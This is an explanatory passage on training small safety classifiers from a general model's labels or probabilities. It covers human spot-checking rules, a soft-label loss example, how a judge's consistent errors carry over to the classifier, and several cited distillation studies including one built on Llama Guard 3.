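A general model can do much of the labelling needed to train a small classifier, which combines the general model's flexibility with the classifier's speed. The team writes a rubric and has the general model label a large set of texts. People check a sample, especially the close cases, and correct the rubric or the labels. The team then trains the classifier on the resulting labels and tests it on texts that people have labelled independently.

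According to *ExpGuard*, HarmBench's developers built its classifier by training Llama 2 13B on labels from GPT-4 over several rounds. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also trained AdaGuard on verdicts that other models generated and people then checked for quality.

Yang and colleagues used a similar process to label their test responses, and their rules for human checking would suit training data too. Three general models labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label stood, and experts inspected 20% of those cases. Otherwise a fourth model decided, and experts inspected 40% of the cases where two models had agreed and 80% of those where all three had differed. This concentrates human work on disagreements, but most unanimous mistakes would survive because experts never see 80% of the unanimous cases. Because the study tested its seven classifiers largely against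 general models' labels, it also can't show whether the classifiers were better than those models.

The training target can be the general model's probability instead of its label. If a forced read gives "harmful" 0.56, the loss becomes −0.56 × ln(p) − 0.44 × ln(1 − p), where p is the small classifier's probability of "harmful". The loss is lowest at p = 0.56, so the classifier learns to score the text as borderline, whereas a label of "harmful" would push p towards 1. This works only if the general model's probabilities reflect how uncertain the verdict is. An overconfident judge will teach the classifier to be overconfident, and a probability read after written reasoning is usually so close to 0 or 1 that it adds almost nothing to the label.

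A small classifier trained on a general model's verdicts can partly average out the model's random errors, but it will learn the consistent ones. If the general model always labels dangerous financial advice harmless, the classifier will probably learn to do the same. Testing it on more labels from the same model would show high agreement and hide the problem. Suppose the general model is wrong on 10% of texts and the classifier disagrees with it on 5%. The classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, to 15%, if every disagreement adds one. Only independent human labels can narrow that range.

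In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) labelled about 97,000 prompts with Llama Guard 3, rather than a general model, and trained several much smaller models to reproduce its verdicts. One of these takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, with no graphics card.

The small models were tested on 6,361 prompts whose labels did not come from Llama Guard. On adversarial prompts, they performed about as well as Llama Guard. Of 600 harmless prompts, the smallest text-generating model wrongly flagged 3.8% and Llama Guard 4.8%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Llama Guard was still better on a separate set of clearly worded prompts, so the small models gave up some accuracy to run on cheap hardware.
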